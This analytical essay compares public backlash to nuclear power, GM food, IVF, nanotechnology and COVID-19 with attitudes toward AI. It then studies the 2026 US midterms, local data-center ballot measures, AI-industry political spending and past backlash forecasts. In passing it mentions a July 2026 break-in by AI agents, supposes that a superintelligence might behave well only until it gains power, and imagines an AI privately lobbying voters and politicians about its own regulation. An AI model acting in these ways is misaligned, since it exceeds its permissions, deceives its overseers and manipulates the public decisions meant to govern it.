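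Sixty-three percent of the women in the Harris poll would have prohibited IVF until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects, while 24% wanted it available at once. Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, recalls that medical experts were also debating whether the procedure could produce a normal baby. Every healthy child was evidence about this worry that anyone could understand. Superintelligence has no equally plain test, because a system that has behaved well so far might behave differently when it has more power.

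IVF is now widely accepted. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of Americans called it morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong. But opinion on discarding embryos, the most contested part of the procedure, looks much as it did in 1978. In Harris's polling that year, women said by 45% to 40% that they would allow doctors to discard spare embryos. In 2024, Americans said by 49% to 43% that destroying frozen embryos was moral. The questions and samples differ, but there is little sign that getting used to IVF settled the argument about embryos.

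A restriction on federal funding for IVF research lasted long after the public had accepted the treatment and couples could have it. After the 1978 birth, Gallup wrote that most Americans would approve if the government paid for the research, but it had asked about the procedure without mentioning federal money. Harris asked about funding, and women opposed it by 50% to 42%. Forty years later, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, federal funds were still not available for this type of work.

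### The backlash that nanotechnology escaped

In the 2000s, some researchers expected nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a meter across, to become as controversial as nuclear power and GM food. Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" (*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, 2009). They based the warning on experiments, the best known of which is in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009).

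Kahan and colleagues tested the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that support for nanotechnology will grow as people learn about it. In polls, people who said they knew about it were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. The researchers surveyed about 1,800 Americans and gave some of them balanced information about the risks and benefits. About 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

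Reading the information divided people by their values. Readers with individualistic and hierarchical values were more likely than people who read nothing to see mainly benefits, while readers with egalitarian and communitarian values were more likely to see mainly risks. Kahan and colleagues call this *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about an activity's dangers that fit one's moral view of it. For example, someone who admires business finds it easier to believe that its products are safe.

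People who already knew about nanotechnology also tended to hold the values that led others to favor it. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan explains that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies first. So the polls showed who had heard of nanotechnology early, but were little help in predicting how everyone else would react once they heard of it. The same caution applies to the finding that heavy users of AI view it less negatively than other people.

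Kahan and Rejeski describe two further experiments that help explain when such a division might appear in public. In one, people adopted the view of whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values. When experts of every type appeared on both sides, the division shrank. In the other, describing nanotechnology as a defense against dangers such as arsenic in groundwater made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier. Companies that promote advanced AI as protection against other catastrophes might likewise make people think AI is riskier.

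Nanotechnology has not provoked a political movement comparable to the campaign against GM food in either Europe or the United States. In February 2010, only 45% of Europeans said they had heard of it, according to the European Commission, and about six in ten of those with an opinion supported its use in consumer products. The lack of a movement doesn't refute the experiments, because most people never received the information that had divided the participants. The experiments could show only how people might divide if they paid attention to nanotechnology, and nothing made them do so. Kahan and Rejeski had also said that controversy was not inevitable.

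AI has already passed that point, since most Americans have used it and many have a view of it. Superintelligence is closer to where nanotechnology was in 2009, in that many people have opinions about it but know little.

### COVID-19 and sudden alarm

Herd's comparison with COVID-19 rests on speed, and events in early 2020 did move fast. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on the last day of 2019. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, and by early April most US states had ordered residents to stay at home. Government actions are only an indirect measure of what people felt, but it is hard to believe that so many people would have complied if they had not been worried.

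COVID-19 shows that an obscure danger can come to dominate national life in about three months. It is weaker evidence that AGI would do the same. People feared that the virus would kill them or their parents, newspapers printed the number of deaths every day, and Americans could see in northern Italy's hospitals what might happen at home. The threat was also easy to understand because everyone had been ill before. Unlike the virus, a new AI system would probably have millions of satisfied customers and a company with a strong incentive to reassure the public.

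The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents had none of the features that made the virus so alarming, which may be why poll results hardly changed. An AI that had killed people and seemed likely to kill more would be a closer parallel. In that case, a rapid change like the one in 2020 seems plausible, and today's polls would be a poor basis for predicting its size.

Covid-19 alarmed Americans quickly, but within months they had divided along party lines over masks and closures. Similarly, a government that wanted to restrict AI after a frightening incident might have broad support at first and much less by the time a legislature voted.

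### Why some opposition lasted

| Case | Opinion beforehand | What happened | Opinion afterward | Policy and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Two to one in favor (October 1978) | Accident in March 1979 | Lead for new plants fell from 26 points to 1, then recovered to 12 within a year | Stricter regulation after the accident; many cancellations came before it |
| GM food, European Union | Majority support in 8 of 15 countries (1996) | First imports, amid failures of regulation elsewhere | Majority support in 3 of 15 countries by 1999 and in none by 2010 | No new crops authorized from late 1998, about two years after the first imports |
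| IVF, United States | A majority called it "against God's will" (1969) | First birth in July 1978 | 60% in favor within two weeks; 82% called it acceptable in 2024 | Treatment allowed; federal research money still withheld forty years later |
| Nanotechnology, United States and Europe | Little knowledge, many quick opinions | No event that drew wide attention | Mostly favorable among Europeans with a view (2010) | No broad restrictions |
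| COVID-19, United States | Almost no awareness (December 2019) | Rapid spread and deaths | Alarm within weeks, then division by party | Stay-at-home orders within about three months |

Opposition to GM food outlasted dread of IVF, which faded if it was ever widespread. The most obvious difference is that IVF gave people something they badly wanted. By its fortieth anniversary, a third of Americans had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had, according to Pew Research Center's *A third of U.S. adults say they have used fertility treatments*. The first GM crops helped farmers more than shoppers, and the Eurobarometer found that people widely saw GM food as "not being useful", according to FoodNavigator's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report* (2006).

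The 2010 survey comes close to testing this explanation. It asked about GM food in general and about apples with a gene from another species, which growers could raise with less pesticide. Among people with an opinion, 27% supported GM food and 33% supported the apples, although both involved the same kind of modification. Naming a benefit may explain the 6-point gap, but support was still well below a majority. Support was 55% for apples that offered the same benefit but used a gene from wild apples, so whether the change seemed natural apparently mattered more.

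People may stay angry after their fear fades if they have someone to blame. After Three Mile Island, majorities in several polls accused the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger. Opponents of GM food could blame the companies that sold the seeds, and European regulators had already lost people's trust over BSE. Nanotechnology had no widely known company or official to blame. Advanced AI has a few well-known companies that would be easy to blame, and most Americans already doubt that such companies will act responsibly.

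Opponents of a technology can win without persuading the country when they have a local site to contest. In 1978, Americans favored building more nuclear plants but opposed having one in their own community. The Nation describes how protesters at Seabrook in New Hampshire and Diablo Canyon in California became experts on the faults of those particular plants. Data centers give AI's critics similar targets, which critics of nanotechnology lacked.

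Organized groups matter because they keep working after everyone else has lost interest. Anti-abortion groups objected to IVF from the start. They didn't stop couples from using it, but the limits on federal research money have lasted far longer than any public unease about the babies. IVF is the most useful case for separating the effects of personal benefit and organized opposition, since it had both an obvious benefit and a determined movement against it. The benefit seems to have kept the treatment available, while the movement had more success in limiting research funding, which most voters never noticed.

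Nuclear power and GM food each had someone to blame, sites to contest and a movement against it, and neither gave ordinary people a benefit they could easily see. Because the two cases share all four features, they can't show which mattered most or whether any one would have been enough. Other explanations also fit, since people have strong feelings about what they eat and many associated nuclear plants with nuclear weapons. With five cases and at least as many possible causes, almost any account can be made to fit.

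The cases are also a biased selection. People remember nuclear power and GM food because they became controversial, and IVF because its success made the early fears look foolish. Nobody writes histories of the many inventions that caused mild concern in one survey and none afterward. Including nanotechnology corrects this a little, but it too is remembered only because researchers had predicted a controversy. Forecasters would most like to know how often early unease turns into lasting opposition, but a handful of famous examples isn't enough to estimate that.

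Finally, none of these technologies had goals or could adapt its plans when people tried to stop it, even though a virus can spread and a modified plant can reproduce without human help. An AI as capable as a person could also answer its critics, advise politicians and talk privately with voters about whether to restrict it. It is unclear from the history of earlier technologies whether this would reassure people or horrify them.

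## The 2026 US elections and earlier forecasts of backlash

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, and voters in ten states also decided dozens of local measures about data centers. Like nuclear plants, data centers gave opponents a local target, and many people living nearby could vote on them. The election is the best evidence so far of what Americans do about AI, rather than what they tell pollsters, although the votes related to AI were mostly about data centers.

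### How much the issue mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports big majorities against local data centers nationally and in every Senate battleground. Both results may come from the same interviews. In 2025, the research company SSRS conducted a single voter poll for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC, according to CBS News, and that arrangement may have continued.

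Separate polls found similar levels of opposition. A Heatmap survey in August found 75% opposed, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and Quinnipiac found 72% in September. Only 49% had been opposed in the Annenberg survey early in the year, but respondents could choose neither side, and 70% of those who chose a side were opposed. Opposition had probably grown by November, but by much less than the gap between 49% and 76% suggests.

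Voters also rated how much each of five issues mattered to their vote. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives the results for 79,668 voters, as posted by the reporter Tim Alberta:

| Issue | Crucial or major factor | Minor factor or none |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of living | 89% | 11% |
| Iran war | 74% | 26% |
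| Immigration enforcement | 73% | 27% |
| AI and data centers | 56% | 44% |

Townhall is a partisan site, but its 56% matches the NBC figures that Nazzaro and Frazin report, in which 23% called data centers a "crucial" factor and 33% a "major" one.

The 56% is less impressive than it sounds, because voters could rate every issue as important. The middle column adds up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. Corruption and the cost of living were also far ahead in the share of voters who chose the strongest answer, "crucial". Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living.

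Few people choose AI when pollsters make them pick a single issue. In an NBC poll in October, 3% said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. That is compatible with the 56%, which counts everyone who gave the issue any real weight. The 23% who called it crucial may be the most useful of the three for a forecaster, because it leaves out people who were merely agreeing that one more thing mattered.

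News outlets also describe the exit poll's question differently. Townhall uses "AI & data centers", while CBS News and Reason use "AI data centers". A voter worried about her job or extinction could count "AI and data centers" as crucial, but would have less reason to choose "AI data centers" unless a company was planning one nearby. The 56% is therefore poor evidence of how much AI itself mattered to voters.

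### What the ballot measures did

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favored new limits or requirements on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, with all 41 counted. This is the most widely repeated result of the election, but describing it as 40 limits passing is less accurate, because some voters were asked to approve a data center and refused.

About half of the measures were in Ohio. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 measures in 18 communities, not counting votes to remove officials, and the restrictive side won all of them.

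| What the restrictive side achieved | Where | Its share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on data centers of any size | Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky | 76–82% |
| Ban above 7.5 megawatts | Urbana | 77% |
| Ban above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton | 61–80% |
| Reversal of four zoning changes next to a proposed data center campus | Wilmington (four measures) | At least 79% |
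| Rejection of the village's agreement with a data center company | Ashville | 82% |
| Advice to the village not to allow data centers | Monroeville | 87% |
| A financial guarantee from developers who want tax incentives, and noise rules | Perry | 87% |
| A citywide vote on any very large development | Grove City | 54.6% |
| Zoning review for "higher-impact development" | Monroe Township, Sprigg | 53–60% |

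These results were still unofficial on November 10, and Ohio's counties had until November 24 to certify them. Most margins are too wide for late ballots to change the outcome, but Sprigg is a small township, and its 53% is close enough that they could.

The side favoring restrictions won nearly everywhere in every tally, though national totals vary with what people count. Nazzaro and Frazin give 41 measures, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports 47, of which 44 had gone against data centers, one had gone in favor and two were undecided. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a full-year count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went in favor of limits. Reason reports two losses for the anti-data center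 side rather than one, perhaps because it counted a second community's "no" vote as a loss. That vote refused to open public land to data centers, so the industry lost there as well.

Some headlines made the measures sound stronger than they were. The New Republic's claim that ten states "all voted to ban" data centers is wrong, because these were local votes and many were for something milder than a ban. Voters in Maine approved a 180-day pause. O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that 71.85% of voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban, but only on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. National Law Review explains that limits of this size roughly separate ordinary data centers from enormous "hyperscale" campuses. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects most of those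 in Ohio to go ahead.

Ohio as a whole did not ban data centers either. Campaigners needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to get a statewide vote on banning data centers above 25 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The proposal didn't qualify, and its supporters are now aiming for 2027.

The places that voted were not typical, because someone there had organized a petition, often against a specific project. The 11 local bans in Ohio won an average of 73% of the vote. In a statewide poll in October, 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and limits on power use, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A statewide ban might well pass, but it would be unlikely to get 73%.

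Harwood, North Dakota (population about 800), was the exception. About three-quarters of its voters rejected a measure that would have made the town hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. *US midterms* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) reports that a company had begun building a data center there less than a month after residents found out about it. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. The data center was going up regardless, and objecting could lose the town money, since a councilman warned that the company might try to remove its site from the town, along with the tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who had led the petition, said the wording on the ballot was so unattractive that "even I would've voted no".

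Voters in two Ohio cities went beyond limiting construction and removed officials from office. Piqua recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta. At least 70% voted to remove each of them. In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor. These recalls are stronger evidence than the bans that the issue matters to voters, because someone who only mildly dislikes data centers can easily vote for a ban, whereas a recall means removing an official over the issue. But the recalls happened in only two small cities, so they can't show how many Americans feel that strongly.

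### What they objected to

A team of survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 to explain their views of data centers in their own words. In an article republished by Talking Points Memo (2026), they report that 65% opposed building data centers in their community, and that people gave these reasons:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
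| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The environment clearly comes first. Quality of life and distrust of AI are too close to rank, because a two-point difference in a sample of 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

The low figure for utility bills is surprising, because WVXU's reporter found that data centers had become part of a wider argument about affordability, and Reason calls electricity prices voters' main concern with them. People may have started to worry more about bills between August and November, as candidates advertised on the subject. The researchers may also have counted some complaints about bills under other categories. They quote one person under quality of life who complained of "noise issues, energy issues and visual site", and "energy issues" might have meant her bill.

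Only the 13% who distrusted AI or its industry were clearly objecting to the technology. One of them thought AI should be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", similar to the "not until it is safe" answer many people gave Bryson Gillette about superhuman AI. The survey probably undercounts such views because its question was about construction, and someone who feared AI but also worried about the water supply may have mentioned only the water.

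But many organizers were not trying to stop AI. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, suggested that several nearby towns could each host a 25-megawatt data center so that no single city would bear the whole burden. Angela Huffman, who organized against a project in Upper Sandusky, said she didn't oppose AI or development in general. If these two are typical, a company that paid for its own power and built smaller sites could satisfy much of the opposition without changing its AI.

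Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI, as well as rising energy prices. His group has an interest in this interpretation, but some of the exit poll evidence supports it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. CBS News found that voters' opinions of data centers were connected to whether they saw AI as harmful. The affect heuristic would produce such a connection, since people who dislike AI would be quicker to believe that a data center will drain the reservoir.

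The ballot measures offer a rough test of whether people objected to data centers or to any huge building. Grove City, Monroe Township and Sprigg voted on general rules for large or high-impact developments, which won 53% to 60% support. A general measure in Harwood failed. Every Ohio measure aimed directly at data centers won at least 61%. Voters may therefore have disliked something about data centers besides their size. But general rules could also block factories and warehouses that residents might want, and the communities differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that voters were objecting to AI.

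These votes reveal little about attitudes toward superintelligence, because the measures restricted electricity use, land, noise and tax incentives, not what an AI system may do. A Piqua resident could vote for the ban and still support building superintelligence elsewhere, while some Harwood residents who voted against hearings might fear it. The votes could still affect advanced AI, because companies need large data centers to train and run it. If enough towns refused, companies would have to build more slowly or elsewhere. So far they have many other places to build, and National Law Review describes demand for new data centers as strong.

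### Ohio, Texas and the president

Democrats won back both houses of Congress, and they took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning for tough rules on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is hard to tell whether the issue won them those races.

Ohio's Senate race is the strongest case. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%. If data centers moved about one voter in forty from Husted to Brown, they decided the race, and this could have happened even if most people gave the issue little thought. CBS News (2026) reports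 that opponents of local data centers voted for Brown. But so did people who rated the economy badly, and many voters must have belonged to both groups.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that he had paused them "in name only", promised a real moratorium, and won. Steinhauser thought Abbott might have done better if he had changed his position sooner, though probably not well enough to win. Abbott's reversal is easier to interpret than his defeat, because he evidently believed that voters might punish him for having courted the industry.

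Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. In the AP Voter Poll, about two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly eight in ten of them voted for a Democratic House candidate. In Texas, about one in five voters reported severe hardship from inflation, and three-quarters of them voted for the Democratic Senate candidate.

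The change was also too broad for data centers to explain most of it. Latino voters swung 20 points toward Democrats, men 11 and rural voters 11, according to preliminary figures in Townhall. The largest swing, 35 points, was among voters under 30. AI may not be the reason, even though this age group's opinion of AI also worsened the most after 2023. Young voters had just as much reason as anyone to be angry about prices, and they had moved 13 points toward Republicans in 2024, when their opinion of AI was already somewhat more negative than before ChatGPT.

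In an article republished by Talking Points Memo, survey researchers tried to separate views on data centers from party loyalty. Among opponents of local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap must come from Democrats being more likely to oppose data centers (76%, compared with 52% of Republicans). The researchers report that opponents were still more likely to support Democratic candidates after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Even so, people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centers during the campaign.

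Some evidence points the other way. Reason's Christian Britschgi cites an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack. Another possibility is that candidates tried the message where they were already struggling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology policy group, dismissed talk of an AI election or a data center election as "wish-casting".

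Republican voters are perhaps the clearest sign of how limited the effect was. CBS News found that most of them opposed a new data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans. Many evidently supported limits on data centers when they could vote on them directly, since those measures won easily in conservative towns too. But most kept to their party when choosing between candidates with positions on many issues.

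### The money spent for and against regulation

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on candidates based on their positions on AI. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI, which paid for the favorable HarrisX poll, is part of the same network, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The other network, Public First (not the research firm that polled for Politico), wants stricter rules. About half of its money came from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026).

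| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit, the source of these totals, notes that Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. The group's 41 wins therefore don't show that voters approved of its goals. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the candidates the group backed in competitive races lost, including Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

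The race that came closest to isolating AI as an issue was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where party affiliation could not influence the result. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. His record of regulating AI was not popular enough to guarantee him a win. The result does not support a stronger conclusion, because primary voters choose among candidates for many reasons and most had probably never heard of the law.

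The AI networks' withdrawal from general elections may be more informative than their record of wins. An Intercept analysis of federal records, published days before the election and cited by HR NEWS, found that the two biggest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept's reporter thought they cut back once it became clear how the public felt about data centers and AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely withdrew from direct support for candidates in general elections. Fear of the public could explain this for Leading the Future, which would gain little by telling voters that the AI industry liked its candidate. But Public First had public opinion on its side, so that fear can't have been the only reason.

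### Why opinion doesn't automatically become policy

Majorities of Americans wanted slower or safer AI development for at least three years, but the federal government did little to bring it about. The usual explanation is that the issue had low salience, meaning few voters would switch candidates over it. A politician can then ignore the majority without losing many votes, and donors, party leaders and experts have more influence over what she does.

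AI fitted this description in 2025. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described worry about unchecked AI as widespread and not tied to either party, and cited an Edelman poll in which only 17% of Americans wanted more use of AI in everyday life. But in the November 2025 elections in New Jersey, Virginia, California and New York City, voters named the economy as their top issue. In a mid-2026 poll by The Argument, AI was still a low priority for voters.

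Data centers gained political force because they became linked to issues that voters already ranked highly. Even voters who don't care about AI can care about their electricity bills, and a candidate who promises to make technology companies pay for their own power can present it as a policy on living costs. Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist, said that data centers were not the most salient issue but got "wrapped up as part of the affordability conversation". Superintelligence has no such connection yet, though it could gain one if people come to see it as a threat to their jobs.

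Local ballot measures avoid the problem of salience almost entirely, because people who rarely think about data centers can still vote against one. A small, committed group has to collect the signatures (91 people signed in three days in Harwood, where 40 were enough), but in the vote itself, mild opinions count as much as strong ones. This is probably the main reason the local results were so lopsided while the effect on candidates is so hard to find. After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium passed by the legislature, communities around the country turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy.

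Voters have no comparable route to rules on superintelligence, because Americans can't vote directly on federal law, and a town that can refuse a data center could hardly test or license an AI model. To get such rules, voters would have to base their support for candidates on AI policy, or leave the matter to the people who already follow it closely. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote sweeping state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First. They may do more for regulation of advanced AI than the data center votes will, and they won partly because of support from a few wealthy donors.

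Policy since the election has mostly concerned data center construction. Hinojosa has again promised legislation on data centers, and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to pause advanced AI, wants the new House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. President Trump, by contrast, has threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad.

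### How earlier forecasts did

Several people had predicted a backlash against AI. Their forecasts should be judged on more than the direction of opinion, because a forecast can get that right and still be wrong about when people will act, what they will attack or how much difference the backlash will make.

In a 2023 essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash that would stigmatize AI researchers, companies and funders, and so slow the development of AGI. Opinion did move in that direction, and by 2026 the industry's support was embarrassing enough that Bores called an alliance with its worst parts "kryptonite for a campaign". But voters mostly opposed data centers and the officials who approved them. There is little sign that the public shuns AI researchers or that the votes have slowed progress toward AGI.

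Herd's forecast from late 2024 was less accurate about the cause of the backlash, and the rest of it can't be judged yet. He expected people to be alarmed by machines that behaved like humans. The first backlash to reach the ballot was about water, noise and electricity, which would also be concerns if the machines were running a search engine. Herd was writing about reactions to something close to AGI, so he could still turn out to be right about those. But the 2026 election shows that a backlash against AI companies can happen without machines that frighten people.

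The most accurate forecasts came from journalists in November 2025, after Democrats had won state elections in which power bills were a major issue. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press story, forecast that the same anger would shape the midterms and listed California, Georgia, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas as states to watch. A year later, candidates or local measures opposed to data centers had won in all six. Fortune (2025) reported that some observers expected data centers to become a "populist wedge issue". Many of Trump's voters did disagree with him about data centers, but most Republicans who disagreed still voted for his party.

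Weigel was right that the anger would be bipartisan and that Trump's position would be a burden. He was less accurate about Bores. He wrote that the industry's attack had "missed" and boosted the campaign, but Bores lost the primary seven months later.

The industry made its own forecast when it launched the Leading the Future network in August 2025. According to HR NEWS, the plan was to make members of Congress afraid to oppose AI companies by copying a cryptocurrency group that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The network helped defeat Bores but largely avoided the general election. Only a small minority of Americans care about cryptocurrency, whereas most voters already had an unfavorable opinion of AI when its backers tried the same approach.

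Just before the election, campaign operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. If they meant that voters didn't mind data centers, they were badly wrong, but they may have been right that the subject did little to help candidates.

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Target | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, 2023 | Right | Too early to judge | Partly right: companies, not researchers | No sign yet that it has slowed AGI |
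| Herd, late 2024 | Right about alarm, in part | Depends on AGI | Wrong so far | Untested |
| Journalists, November 2025 | Right | Right | Right | Strong locally, unclear in races for office |
| Leading the Future, August 2025 | Wrong | Success in one primary, then retreat | Chose its targets itself | Overestimated its own influence |
| Campaign operatives, November 2026 | Wrong about local measures | Not applicable | Not applicable | Possibly right about candidates |

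The journalists had an easier task than Miller or Herd because they were looking only a year ahead and had just watched people vote on the same subject. They were also predicting behavior from earlier behavior, without having to guess how attitudes toward a chatbot would carry over to future AI. Their success is therefore no evidence that anyone can predict that. None of the six states they named had held a vote on what AI should be allowed to become.

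Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If supporters of Ohio's proposed amendment collect enough signatures for a 2027 vote, that vote will be an early test of his prediction as it applies to data centers. The 2028 presidential election will be a better test of whether the issue of AI can decide national elections, particularly if the candidates disagree about advanced AI and prices are no longer voters' main complaint.
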